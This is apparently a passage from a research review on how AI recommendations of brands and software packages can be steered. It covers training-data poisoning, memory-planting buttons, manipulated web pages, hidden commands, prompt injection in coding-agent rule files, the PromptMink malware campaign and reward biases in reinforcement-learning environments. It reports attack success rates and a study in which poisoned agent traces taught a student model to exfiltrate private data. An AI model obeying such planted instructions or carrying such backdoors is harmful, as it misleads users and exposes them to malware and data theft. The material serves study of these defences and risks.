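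Poisoning has drawbacks for the attacker too. He needs a way to get examples into the training data, and those examples contain the package name, so an investigator who suspects the package can search for them. The poison reaches only users of that model and of any students trained on its outputs, whereas models from four companies produced each of the 104 shared names. An attacker who will take any victim has little reason to use poisoning while models keep inventing names on their own. It makes more sense for someone who wants to target a particular group or needs the model to suggest the name at a dependable rate.

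### When the name is right

A poison can also steer a model toward a real package that contains nothing harmful at the time. For example, a model might learn to prefer a small library for parsing web pages that has worked well for years. After the model's release, the maintainer could sell the library, or an intruder could steal her password, and whoever controls it could then publish a version that copies passwords from every machine that installs it. Spracklen and colleagues treat the corruption of legitimate packages as a different kind of attack from name confusion. In this example, the package exists, its name is spelled correctly, it is the same package the model learned to prefer, and it has a long record of safe releases.

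The planted preference does no harm until control of the package changes, but it increases the number of people exposed when that happens. An existing project that has recorded the exact version it uses keeps the old, safe code until somebody upgrades. A new project that follows the model's recommendation will usually install the latest version, so people who take the model's advice after the takeover are among the first to receive the malicious code.

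Intent would be hard to establish in such a case. The maintainer might have planted the preference only to gain users and get a better price, without knowing what the buyer planned. An intruder might have had nothing to do with the poisoning and picked the package because many new programs were using it. An intruder could also exploit a preference that nobody planted, such as many models' preference for Beautiful Soup. Whoever gained control of that package would reach far more programmers than the owner of an invented name, and the training data would contain no trace of an attack. A company's list of approved package names would not stop the malicious version, because the name would be on the list. The company would have to check each new version before installing it.

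## How are recommendations steered without touching the training data?

A company can get its products recommended without poisoning a model by changing what the finished model reads, such as web pages, software documentation or the notes an assistant keeps about its user. This deployment-time steering doesn't change the model's weights. Real companies already attempt it, while the evidence on brand poisoning comes from researchers' experiments, so deployment-time steering is a better guide to what sellers are willing to do.

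### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

Many assistants save facts about a user and use them in later conversations. In a February post, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to exploit this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites and in emails. Clicking one opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that saves this instruction may later treat it as the user's own preference.

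Microsoft researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found over 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some tried to store whole paragraphs of marketing copy. The companies needed little skill because free tools, including an npm package, generate the buttons.

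Microsoft's findings are about attempts to change recommendations. For a button to succeed, a reader has to click it, the assistant has to save the instruction, the reader has to ask a relevant question later, and the saved instruction has to alter the answer. Microsoft reported no rate for any of these steps, and its example of an executive who picks a cloud provider because of a planted memory is invented. It also says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviors people had reported in its own Copilot no longer worked. Its count of prompts comes from links in email traffic, so it may leave out buttons that appeared only on web pages.

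The post is good evidence of motive, because at least 31 businesses were willing to influence an assistant without telling its user once a plugin made this easy. That makes it more plausible that some company would poison training data for the same purpose, but it doesn't show that any company has. Slipping examples into another company's dataset requires access and is much harder to excuse than putting a button on one's own website, which is easy to add and to pass off as ordinary marketing.

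### Pages that sellers write

Assistants that search the web can also pick up a seller's claims from the pages they find. Marketers call writing for such assistants generative engine optimization (GEO). *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) reports that a China Central Television program in March 2026 exposed operators who posted fake reviews and could get an invented brand into the top recommendations of popular Chinese assistants within hours. This is stronger evidence than Microsoft's links because the recommendations changed, but a television exposé doesn't show how often the method works.

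Luo and Chen measured how often edited web pages steer recommendations, without posting anything online. They chose 225 products, searched the web in Chinese for each and saved ten results. In copies of the top three pages, they replaced the main real brand with an invented one. They then gave all ten pages to 12 models and asked for recommendations. The invented brand appeared in 13.3% of answers from the most resistant model and 73.8% from the least resistant. It never appeared in 275 tests with unedited pages, so the edits account for nearly all of the effect. When models recommended the invented brand, they put it first 57% of the time.

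Editing only the first search result steered the recommendations of the two most vulnerable models in 27% of tests. The edited page had almost no effect when it appeared lower in the results. A seller may not need to own a highly ranked website, since more than half of the first results came from forums, blogs and other sites where anyone with an account can post.

The models recommended the invented brand least often where they already had information about the real brands. On average, it appeared in 23% of answers about phones and computers but 82% of answers about places to eat. Larger models weren't reliably safer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented brand about three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash. Telling the six closed models to be skeptical increased how often they recommended it by 24 percentage points on average. Ranking pages by credibility helped every model but removed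 only a sixth of the fake recommendations.

In the main test, each edit removed a real brand and added an invented one. The attack was weaker on average when the researchers left the real brands in place and only added a promotional paragraph. They assumed that a seller could get three pages to the top of the search results.

Shoppers are more likely to encounter a real product that doesn't suit them than a brand that doesn't exist. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the first case using 600 requests for six kinds of product, including baby monitors and office chairs. Each request came with about 20 candidate products and pages describing them. In each test, the researchers rewrote one seller's page to promote a product that often lacked something the shopper had called essential, and left the other pages truthful. For comparison, they rewrote the same page truthfully at about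 the same length. The table shows the percentage of tests in which the promoted product reached the model's top three, averaged over eight realistic styles of promotion.

| Model | Truthful page | Promotional page | Promotional page, with evidence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4 | 79.6 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1 | 78.3 | 39.1 |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7 | 90.9 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6 | 72.6 | not tested |

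The evidence check required the model to list the important claims about each product and mark which ones the sources supported before ranking anything. It was the best of five defenses, but the promoted product still reached the top three far more often than with a truthful page. Asking only for reasons and citations did not reliably help, and on Qwen it raised the rate by 7.5 points.

With the promotional page, Gemma's first choice violated an essential requirement in 76% of tests, up from 17%. The page therefore made Gemma's answers worse, which a successful content-injection poison would not do. Even so, Gemma's top three included at least one of the most suitable products 68% of the time, compared with 71% before, so a shopper would often see the flawed product next to a good one. GPT-5.5 wrote the promotional pages and worked out what each shopper required, so the results depend partly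 on that model's judgment.

### Why a hidden instruction can backfire

Trying to steer a model toward a brand can also make the model recommend it less often, as *The Injection Paradox* found with two Claude models. The experiment used 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds, including four on a product from Edifier, a lesser-known brand. The researcher altered one of those four and counted how often the product appeared in a model's top two. One version of the document had persuasive wording, such as emotional stories and unfounded claims to be the best. Another had only a hidden instruction to recommend the product. A third used both methods, added a clickbait opening, and was about three times as long. The table gives the rates in percent.

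| Model | Original document | Persuasive wording | Hidden instruction | Everything combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17 | 24 | 40 | 67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 37 | 12 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 70 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54 | 66 | 8 | 0 |

Persuasive wording raised the rate for every model, although the increases for GPT-4o-mini and Opus were small enough to be due to chance. The hidden instruction helped the product on GPT-4o-mini, made no clear difference on Haiku and hurt it badly on Sonnet and Opus. Newer GPT models were not more resistant. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 24% to 82% when the document was longer and contained the instruction.

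The three studies therefore agree about persuasion and disagree only about commands. Luo and Chen's pages contained no commands, and many of the most effective pages in *SafeGEO* worked by misrepresenting the evidence. A false claim about a product looks like any other evidence, so learning to resist commands would not necessarily make a model discount it. Consistent with this, telling the models in *SafeGEO* to disregard instructions in the pages changed the promoted product's rate by at most 3 points.

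When a page does contain a command, the result depends on the model. In *SafeGEO*, pages that addressed AI systems directly got the product into the top three in 76% to 96% of tests on the three smaller models, none of which is a Claude model. *The Injection Paradox* suggests that safety training leads Claude to treat the command as manipulation and then distrust the whole brand. The results for Opus give this some support. Opus recommended Edifier 8% of the time when one document contained the hidden instruction, and 28% of the time when the researcher replaced that document with a review of another brand's earbuds. If Opus had only ignored the altered document, the two rates should have been similar.

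Sonnet's rate was 8% in both cases, as expected if it ignored the document. The evidence for distrust of a whole brand therefore comes from one model and one product. With the combined version, Opus also recommended Apple's earbuds less often, at 42% instead of 76%, but a smaller drop for Samsung's could be chance. Opus never refused to answer and just listed other brands. According to the paper, a company might exploit this by planting a command in a page about a competitor, but the paper does not show that this would work through a live search engine.

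### Steering the choice of a package

Documentation can steer a coding model in the same way. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) tested models that look up documents in a database before writing code. They altered some of the documents to rank highly in the search and recommend an attacker's package in place of a popular one. The attack succeeded in 0% to 96% of requests, depending on the package and the model.

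For Matplotlib, a popular charting library, GPT-4o-mini imported the attacker's package in 68% of its answers. The five other large commercial or open models did so in 3% to 27%. The paper's headline figure of over 50% for this library therefore does not represent most of the models tested, all of which are now old.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, studied rule files, which contain standing instructions for a coding agent. Programmers often download rule files that somebody else wrote. The researchers hid an instruction in such files to replace a familiar package with their own. The attacker supplied the package names, so the models didn't invent them, despite the paper's title.

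In the main experiments, on five open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, the agents imported the attacker's package in 79.3% of the tasks where they would normally have used the real one. The attack succeeded 67.7% of the time when success also required the finished program to work and run the package's code. The replacement offered the same functions as the original, so a programmer could have received a working program without noticing the substitution.

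The researchers used a private copy of a package registry and turned off the steps where a person confirms the agent's actions, so a cautious user would be safer than these figures suggest. They also used an automated search to refine the instruction's wording, and a simpler handwritten version got the package imported in only about 15% of tasks.

A malicious instruction is probably harder to spot in a rule file than in a web page. A command to an AI system looks out of place in a product review, but a rule file consists of commands, and many legitimate ones tell the agent which library to use.

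### The PromptMink case

Criminals have already used package documentation that seems to be written for coding agents. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that Pezo's employer, the security company ReversingLabs, calls PromptMink and attributes to a North Korean group. The attackers published two kinds of package on npm. The bait packages offered useful functions for cryptocurrency programs and contained no malicious code, but each listed many dependencies, including a few packages of the second kind, which stole passwords and keys.

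This arrangement protected the bait packages' reputation. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers republished its code under a new name that day, then updated a bait package to use it. Over seven months, Pezo's team counted 60 packages, with more than 300 versions in total.

The packages came with boastful documentation about how well they worked. Pezo infers from this and the number of packages that the real targets might have been coding agents looking for a package that exactly fits their task. He adds that attackers can test such a lure on a model before publishing it, which is harder to do with human victims. His inference about the targets is plausible, but human programmers read documentation too. He also says the packages fooled agents more successfully than people, but he supports this with two examples involving agents and gives no comparable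 count of human victims.

In one example, a commit (a recorded change to a program's code) added the malicious dependency to an automated cryptocurrency trading program on February 28, 2026. The commit names Claude Opus as a co-author. The program used a bait package that in turn required the malicious one (The Hacker News, 2026), so someone who inspected only the bait package's own code would have found no malware.

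The commit record shows when the dependency entered the project and lists Claude as a co-author of the change. Claude probably did help write it, and nothing in Pezo's account suggests that anyone faked the credit. But a person can add or edit a co-author line, and the security company Panther describes a related campaign in which the operators faked the authorship of commits.

Even if Claude wrote the whole change, the record doesn't show why it used that package. The developer may have asked for it by name. Claude may have found it in a search and relied on its documentation, or it may have seen no other package with the right function. It could have remembered the name from training, but this is less likely because the package was only about five months old. A log of the developer's requests and the pages Claude read could rule out some of these explanations. Repeating the task with plainer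 documentation would test whether the boasts affected Claude's choice.

In Pezo's other example, a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that the same bait package had a function it needed. This suggests that the package's usefulness influenced the bot's choice, but a model's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence of why it made it.

### How steering compares with poisoning

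Poisoning the training data usually lasts longer than these methods. A steered web page stops working when it drops out of the search results, and a user can delete a planted memory. A malicious rule file stays active until somebody removes it from the project. A poison remains in the model until the developer retrains or retires it. The effects of steering can still outlast the steering, because a malicious package stays in a program after the page that recommended it is gone.

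Poisoning the training data can reach more or fewer people than methods that leave it alone. A planted memory affects one account, and somebody has to click a link to create it. A highly ranked web page can influence every assistant that reads it, whichever company made the model, and Luo and Chen's edited pages worked on all 12 of the models they tested. A poison affects only one model and the models trained on its outputs, but it also works when the model doesn't search the web.

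Steering is easier to start than poisoning the training data. A seller can add a memory button in minutes, see how assistants respond and change the wording the same day. A poisoner needs a way to get content into the training data and may wait months for the model's release before learning whether the attack worked. However, the poisoner may have to do the work only once, while a seller who relies on web pages has to keep them near the top of the search results as competitors try to displace them.

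Steering is also easier to trace than poisoning. The memory links named the companies they promoted, so Microsoft could count them. An investigator who suspects a web page can remove it from the model's context and ask the same question again, as the experiments on product recommendations did in effect. The equivalent test for poisoning needs a version of the model trained without the poison, which usually only the developer could produce. Tracing steering still requires a record of what the model read, and little can be known without one, as with the PromptMink commit.

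### When steered content becomes training data

Steering can become poisoning if a developer later trains a model on the content used to steer assistants or on the output that resulted. Fake reviews written for today's assistants are public web pages, so a crawler may collect them for the next model's pretraining. A model could also encounter them during a browsing task in reinforcement learning. If documentation persuades a coding agent to use a package and the programmer publishes the code on GitHub, the next model may learn from what looks like an ordinary programmer's choice. This can happen even if the seller only wanted to attract customers in the short term.

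Saved conversations could be an especially effective way for planted recommendations to enter training data. Suppose an assistant recommends a shoe brand because of a planted memory, and its developer later trains on the question and answer without the memory. The training example then pairs an ordinary question with an answer that favors the brand for no visible reason, just as an AutoPoison example does. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the memory in the training example or by discarding conversations that relied on one.

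A simple calculation shows how the effect might build up. Let e be a package's excess share of the code in one generation's training data, above the share it would have if people wrote all the code. Suppose that a model reproduces the shares in its training data, that steering adds s to the rate at which it chooses the package, and that models write a fraction m of the code used to train the next generation. The excess in the next generation is then

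> e_next = m × (e + s)

If steering adds 10 percentage points and models write half of the code, the excess is 5 points after one generation and 7.5 after two, and it approaches 10 points. If models write 80% of the code, the excess approaches 40 points. When the steering stops, the excess shrinks by half each generation if models write half of the code, but only by a fifth if they write 80%. These numbers are illustrative. Developers filter their data and keep older code in it, which would slow the process.

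None of the steering studies described above tested whether altered pages or code affect models later trained on them. Ye and colleagues say that their document collections closely resemble the data used to train language models, but they assumed that the models they tested had clean training data. Research on poisoning provides partial evidence. Clean instruction tuning removed most of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted in their larger models, so a few steered pages would probably have little lasting effect. But their experiments don't cover published code or saved conversations.

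To measure directly how much of the steering passes into a model's weights, researchers could start with a package that became popular mainly because agents recommended it. They could count how often it appears in successive collections of public code, then train two models that differ only in whether their data includes the programs those agents wrote. The effect would be the difference in how often the two models choose the package.

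## How could steering enter through a reinforcement learning environment?

Outsiders often supply the task, files, tools or grader in reinforcement learning, and any of these can make attempts that use one library more common or more successful. The model writes its own attempts, so an outsider who wants to promote a library can't simply give it an example to copy.

### How developers build an environment

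A coding environment often starts from a bug that somebody has already fixed. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes building more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages from real bug reports and feature requests. The developers paired each report or request with the code change that resolved it and filtered out poor examples. An automated pipeline then worked out how to install each project and its dependencies, and set up a container where the project could run. A container is an isolated space on a computer, started from a stored image of the software it needs. The pipeline also identified the tests that failed before the change and passed after it, and the tests that passed both times.

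During training, the agent receives the project as it was before the fix. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks in which the agent can run commands and edit files for up to 200 turns before its work is checked with the project's tests. The researchers' company, Prime Intellect, stored over 20,000 images with projects already installed so that each attempt could start almost immediately. Whoever prepares such an image chooses which packages are available to the agent when it starts.

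Models can also write the tasks. For *GLM-5*, a coding agent took a web page about programming, wrote a task based on it, ran an automatic check and revised the task until it passed. If the page is a tutorial for one library, the agent may well build the task around that library. The developers balanced the pages by topic and difficulty, but this would not balance the libraries within a topic.

A web environment is usually a copy of a real site. Barber and Denain give the example of an Airbnb clone in which the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. The agent clicks and types, and the grader checks its final answer. Other environments use the live web. In INTELLECT-3's research tasks, the model could search the web and open the results, so pages that sellers write to influence assistants could also appear in training.

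### Who supplies the environments

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted more than 35 companies that sell environments and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of cloned websites to train ChatGPT Agent. Investors are still funding these companies. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July from investors that included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta insiders (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato raised $16 million in October to simulate whole jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

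Vendors often sell the same environment to several AI developers, because exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, according to Barber and Denain. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* says Chinese developers reportedly buy exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI. A steered environment could therefore give models from rival companies the same preference, which would then look like ordinary popularity. The VIBench study, for example, measured a developer's bias by subtracting rival models' choice rate, so a preference shared by all the models would cancel out.

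Developers can also get environments from public collections. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reports that the company gathered more than 400 environments and evaluations in two months through bounties and a residency program. *Own Your Intelligence* now puts the number of community environments on the company's hub at over 2,500. INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model, trained on environments from this hub. Its math, code, science, logic and search environments were on Prime Intellect's own account, so it doesn't show a stranger's environment reaching a large training run. But the tasks in those environments came largely from datasets that other groups had released.

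Some suppliers also sell the kind of software their tasks involve. Zapier, which connects other companies' apps, built a benchmark of 600 office-automation tasks, and Prime Intellect advertises that one command starts a training run on it. Prime Intellect and NVIDIA also built 2,500 enterprise tasks to train one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Someone has to decide which products appear in such tasks and how well the simulated versions work, though nothing in these accounts suggests that any of the companies tried to favor a product.

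### Parts that change what the model sees

The wording of a task can name or suggest a library. If the task says to extract the headings with lxml, nearly every attempt will use lxml, so training will have few attempts with other libraries to compare them against. The model learns to use lxml well and to follow instructions, but gets little reason to prefer lxml to Beautiful Soup when the user hasn't specified a library. If the task only suggests lxml and leaves the choice open, training can compare the two. Both kinds of wording have innocent causes. Bug reports from a project that already uses lxml will mention it, and *GLM-5* describes adding requirements to task descriptions so that the model's solution would fit the tests.

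If the environment includes a good manual for one library, the model is also more likely to try that library, and the manual may raise the success rate by showing how to use it correctly. This can happen without any intent to steer the model, because real projects come with their own manuals and some maintainers write better ones than others.

The wording and the manual can both determine which choices the model tries often enough for training to reinforce, even though neither changes the reward. Suppose a model uses a library in one attempt out of 1,000. Only about 1% of groups of ten attempts will include that library, so training will seldom reinforce it. If a manual raises the rate to one in ten, about 65% of groups will include it, and even a small difference in reward can then have an effect.

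Example solutions can change a model through supervised training, without any reward. Barber and Denain report that developers use successful attempts as training examples, and that developers behind the frontier tend to rely more on this method because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. The model learns to reproduce the solution, including the line that imports a library, as in the attacks on instruction tuning.

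The person who wrote an example may simply have used the library they knew best. An attacker might not have to write the example at all. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a web page that the recording agent reads can be enough.

### Parts that change which attempts succeed

The packages installed in the container affect how often attempts with each library succeed. If Beautiful Soup is installed and lxml isn't, an attempt that uses lxml has to install it first, which may fail or use up the remaining turns. Many environments install packages from a mirror, a private copy of a package registry, and the mirror may lack one of the libraries or have only an old version of it.

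This kind of imbalance can easily arise by accident, because building environments is difficult. In *DockSmith*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to build environments. It had the best result of any open model on one benchmark, but scored only 39.72% on whether tests failed before a fix and passed after it. In *EnvAgent* (2026), a purpose-built system produced working environments for an average of 43.5 out of 54 projects, while Codex and Claude Code managed 23.5. Network limits add to the difficulty. Senghaas and colleagues note that public stores of container images limit download speeds, which blocks thousands of simultaneous requests. Downloading a package during a task could hit a similar limit, while a package that is already installed would work every time.

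Tests can also favor a library by accepting only its interface. A test that expects a plain list of headings treats both parsing functions alike, but one that expects the objects Beautiful Soup returns will reject a correct answer written with lxml. When this is unintentional, it is usually because the author checked the test against only one solution. Graders make similar mistakes in mathematics, where there is no product to favor. Senghaas and colleagues' rule-based checker rejected enough correct answers that they had a judge model review every rejection.

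In a simulated shop, the order of the listings changes what the model sees, and a broken checkout page changes which purchases succeed. If one seller's "buy" button works and another's doesn't, a model that has to complete a purchase will learn to use the first seller. Unintentional bugs are a common cause of such differences. One researcher told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful."

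Some environments also simulate the execution of code. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a system in which one language model predicts what a program would print and another predicts whether it would pass the tests. The developers trained both on records of real runs. If those records contained many more successful runs with Beautiful Soup than with lxml, the simulator might predict success for Beautiful Soup too often. This is conjecture, but such a bias could arise without anyone writing it into a task.

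### Parts that change the reward

A judge's rubric can change the reward directly. For tasks without a clear right answer, such as making good slides, vendors often hire specialists to write the grading criteria. ChinaTalk mentions management consultants and designers. A criterion for the heading parser might give credit for using "a modern, widely supported library". Two working programs would then get different scores if the judge thought only one used such a library.

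The specialist may just be following the conventions of his profession, and a judge model may have its own preferences, as GPT-4o seems to have had when it rated answers for Tulu 3. *GLM-5* reports that open-source judge models can introduce systematic bias when they score answers to search questions. That finding comes from evaluation, but a judge used in training could have the same problem.

A preference can influence training without dominating the rubric. Environments on Prime Intellect's hub can combine several scores, each with its own weight, so a developer can easily add a small style score to the test results. How much this affects the model depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates.

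### When two libraries both solve the task

Suppose a model chooses library A with probability p and library B otherwise. If attempts with A and B earn r_A and r_B on average, the expected reward is

> p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_B

and raising p by a small amount changes it in proportion to r_A − r_B. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction that increases expected reward, called the policy gradient. When both libraries solve the task equally often and earn the same reward, the expected gradient on the choice is zero. Training gives the model no reason to change its preference, whether A starts at 10% or at 90%.

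Real training estimates this gradient from a limited number of attempts, so chance can still shift which library the model chooses. If four attempts use A, four use B, and each has a 50% probability of passing, the two libraries will pass equally often in only 27% of such groups. In the rest, one passes more often by luck, and the update favors it. These errors don't consistently favor either library and mostly cancel over many tasks, but without a further constraint, nothing returns the model to its original mix of libraries.

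Training may also narrow a model's choices more than this simple calculation suggests. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found that several common training methods made a model's alternative strategies for solving reasoning problems increasingly hard to reach. They argue mathematically that the training itself concentrates the model on one strategy, although their proof depends on particular conditions. They studied methods of reasoning rather than choices of package, but if the result carries over, reinforcement learning could give a model a strong preference for one library without anyone planting that preference.

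Now suppose B's installation fails at random in 20% of runs. Those runs get a reward of 0, and all other runs pass and get 1. The average reward is then 1 for runs using A and 0.8 for runs using B, so A has an advantage of 0.2 even though both libraries work perfectly once installed. Without any constraint, the model would earn the most by always using A.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

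> objective = expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. At the ideal optimum, the odds of choosing A over B are

> new odds = starting odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

With β at 0.05, the odds of choosing A grow by a factor of exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55. If the model initially chose A 10% of the time, the odds go from 9 to 1 against to about 6 to 1 in favor, so it would then choose A about 86% of the time. An installation problem that affects one run in five could therefore be enough to make A the model's usual choice.

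The KL penalty limits the effect but doesn't remove it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under such a penalty gives every option some probability if the starting model did. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure toward a single outcome and that the penalty only opposes it. The balance depends on the ratio of the reward gap to β, the penalty's weight, so a weaker penalty makes small gaps matter more. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same for differences in success rate. With β at 0.02, A's share in the example would exceed 99.9%. The objective that *GLM-5* gives for agent tasks has no KL penalty.

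### What the installation example assumes

The calculation assumes that the failures are outside the model's control. If B instead fails because the model writes the wrong install command in 20% of attempts, training can teach it the right command, and the incentive to abandon B is much weaker. At the ideal optimum under the same penalty, A's odds would rise by a factor of only 1/0.8, or 1.25, and its share would go from 10% to about 12%.

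Retrying would also help B. If failures are independent and the agent always tries a second time, only 4% of runs fail. The reward gap then falls to 0.04, and A's share at the optimum falls to about 20%. Retrying would not help if the mirror didn't carry the package.

Developers remove some of these failures from the data. For *GLM-5*, they recorded why each attempt failed and excluded the ones where the environment had crashed. Senghaas and colleagues likewise ignored attempts whose sandbox (the isolated container that runs the code) had failed. These rules remove the reward gap if the failed installations of B crash the sandbox. But if the installer prints an error and the sandbox keeps running, the attempt probably counts as the model's own failure, and the gap remains.

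The example shows how far the objective favors A, but 86% is not a forecast because training also stops before it reaches the optimum. The actual change depends on how long the model trains, how many tasks involve the choice, and whether other environments favor B.

### Why a tiny bonus can matter

Much current training compares attempts at the same task with each other. In the widely used method GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts, and each one receives an advantage, as Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, write it:

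> advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Dividing by the standard deviation makes tasks with different reward scales comparable. If all attempts earn the same reward, comparing them provides no training signal.

Suppose every attempt passes, but a judge gives those with A a small bonus e. Attempts with A earn 1 + e and the others earn 1. If a share p of the group used A, then

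> group mean = 1 + p × e
>
> standard deviation = e × √(p(1 − p))
>
> advantage of A = (1 − p) × e / (e × √(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p)/p)

The bonus e cancels, so a criterion that hardly affects the score can determine the whole update. If one attempt in ten used A, its advantage is √9, or 3, whether the bonus was 0.1 or 0.001. The other nine attempts each have an advantage of −1/3, although their programs are just as good.

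GRPO applies the advantage to the whole attempt, including the parts unrelated to the library. Those parts differ from task to task, so their effects partly cancel when the model trains on many tasks. If the same import repeatedly receives the bonus, its effects add up.

The result depends heavily on every attempt in the group passing. The table shows how much greater the advantage is for a passing attempt that uses A than for one that uses B, when the bonus is 0.01 and one of the ten attempts in the group uses A.

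| Failed attempts in the group | Difference with GRPO's normalization | Difference when subtracting only the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.01 |

A single failure in a group reduces the effect a hundredfold, because the gap between passing and failing then makes up most of the standard deviation. Groups without failures are uncommon on hard tasks. If each attempt has a 70% chance of passing, all ten pass only 3% of the time, compared with 60% if the chance is 95%. The effect should therefore be strongest on easy tasks.

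Developers tend to discard such tasks. Barber and Denain mention that a developer might move on to harder tasks at a pass rate of around 70%, and Senghaas and colleagues filtered out attempts at problems that the model always solved. A filter based on whether the tests passed would discard the group in the example, but one that discards groups with identical rewards would keep it, because the bonus makes the rewards differ.

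Programmers also commonly add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The constant matters only when the bonus is very small. With a constant of 0.0001, a bonus of 0.01 still gives A an advantage of about 2.9, but a bonus of 0.0001 gives it only 0.7.

Other training methods don't divide by the standard deviation. *GLM-5* only subtracts the group mean in its agent training, so a bonus of 0.01 would stay small, though it could still accumulate over a long run. To have much influence, a supplier would need a larger bonus or a difference in the success rate, either of which would be easier to see in the scores.

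### Would the preference transfer to ordinary requests?

A preference for A in a training environment matters to the public only if the model also shows it when a programmer asks an ordinary question. Whether it does depends on what the model learned. If A was installed in every container and B never was, the model could have learned to use A, or it could have learned to check what is installed and use that. Both habits earn the same reward in training, so the reward alone can't determine which one develops. On a user's machine with only B installed, a model with the first habit would install A, while a model with the second would use B.

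OpenAI found that a habit rewarded in one setting can spread to others. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT had offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward meant to encourage it also tended to favor answers that mentioned these creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

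OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as training went on, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The case is unusually similar to an unintended preference for a brand or library because the reward was an accident and the habit did not affect whether answers were correct.

A behavior can increase by the same proportion in two settings and still be much more frequent in one of them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. Part of this difference must come from the personality's instructions, which asked for playful language. But the difference suggests that a preference could spread to ordinary requests and still be much weaker there than in the setting that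 rewarded it.

A preference for a library could spread less readily than a figure of speech. A model can mention goblins in an answer on almost any subject, whereas a parsing library is useful only for certain programs. Ordinary coding requests may also come with an existing project whose libraries the model has good reason to keep. But a request for a new web scraper closely resembles a training task about web scraping, so the preference wouldn't have to generalize far.

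Reusing the model's answers as training data can extend a preference further. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised training. That model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reused examples, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. But the mechanism is plausible, because once a program with A becomes a supervised example, the model imitates A directly, and removing the original environment from later training would not remove the example.

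Models may also generalize from what they have read about graders. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes an experiment with two ways of writing the same Python code, a for-loop and a more compact form called a list comprehension. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that graders reward list comprehensions while EU law requires for-loops, and a second copy on documents that swapped the two forms. The difference between the copies showed how strongly the model followed the graders' supposed preference.

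They repeated this with versions of the model saved during the reinforcement learning of o3, an older OpenAI model, and the later versions sided with the graders more. A document claiming that graders favor library A might therefore have more influence on a model that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning, even if no environment rewards choosing A. But the researchers planted the information in training documents, so their result doesn't show how far a preference learned from rewards would spread.

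## What have experiments with poisoned environments shown?

No known experiment has altered a reinforcement learning environment and thereby changed which product, library or source a language model prefers. Some of the closest experiments planted a preference for a brand or tool but trained the agent on examples instead of rewards. Others used rewards but planted harmful behavior or made the agent visibly worse at its task.

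### Examples from a tampered environment

*Malice in Agentland*, by Boisvert and colleagues, studies a setup in which developers let a strong "teacher" agent work in an environment, record what it sees and does, and fine-tune a smaller student on these traces. The attacker controls only some of the text the teacher reads. On τ-Bench, which tests customer-service agents that use software tools, this text was the output of a logging tool. On WebArena, a set of imitation websites, it was hidden in a page. Whenever the teacher followed the planted instruction to send private information to an outside server, its trace became a poisoned example.

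| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Poisoned examples | 200 of about 4,000 (5%) | 1,242 of about 54,000 (2.3%) |
| Task success before tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success after tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |
| Attack success before tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after tuning | 100% | 91.7% |

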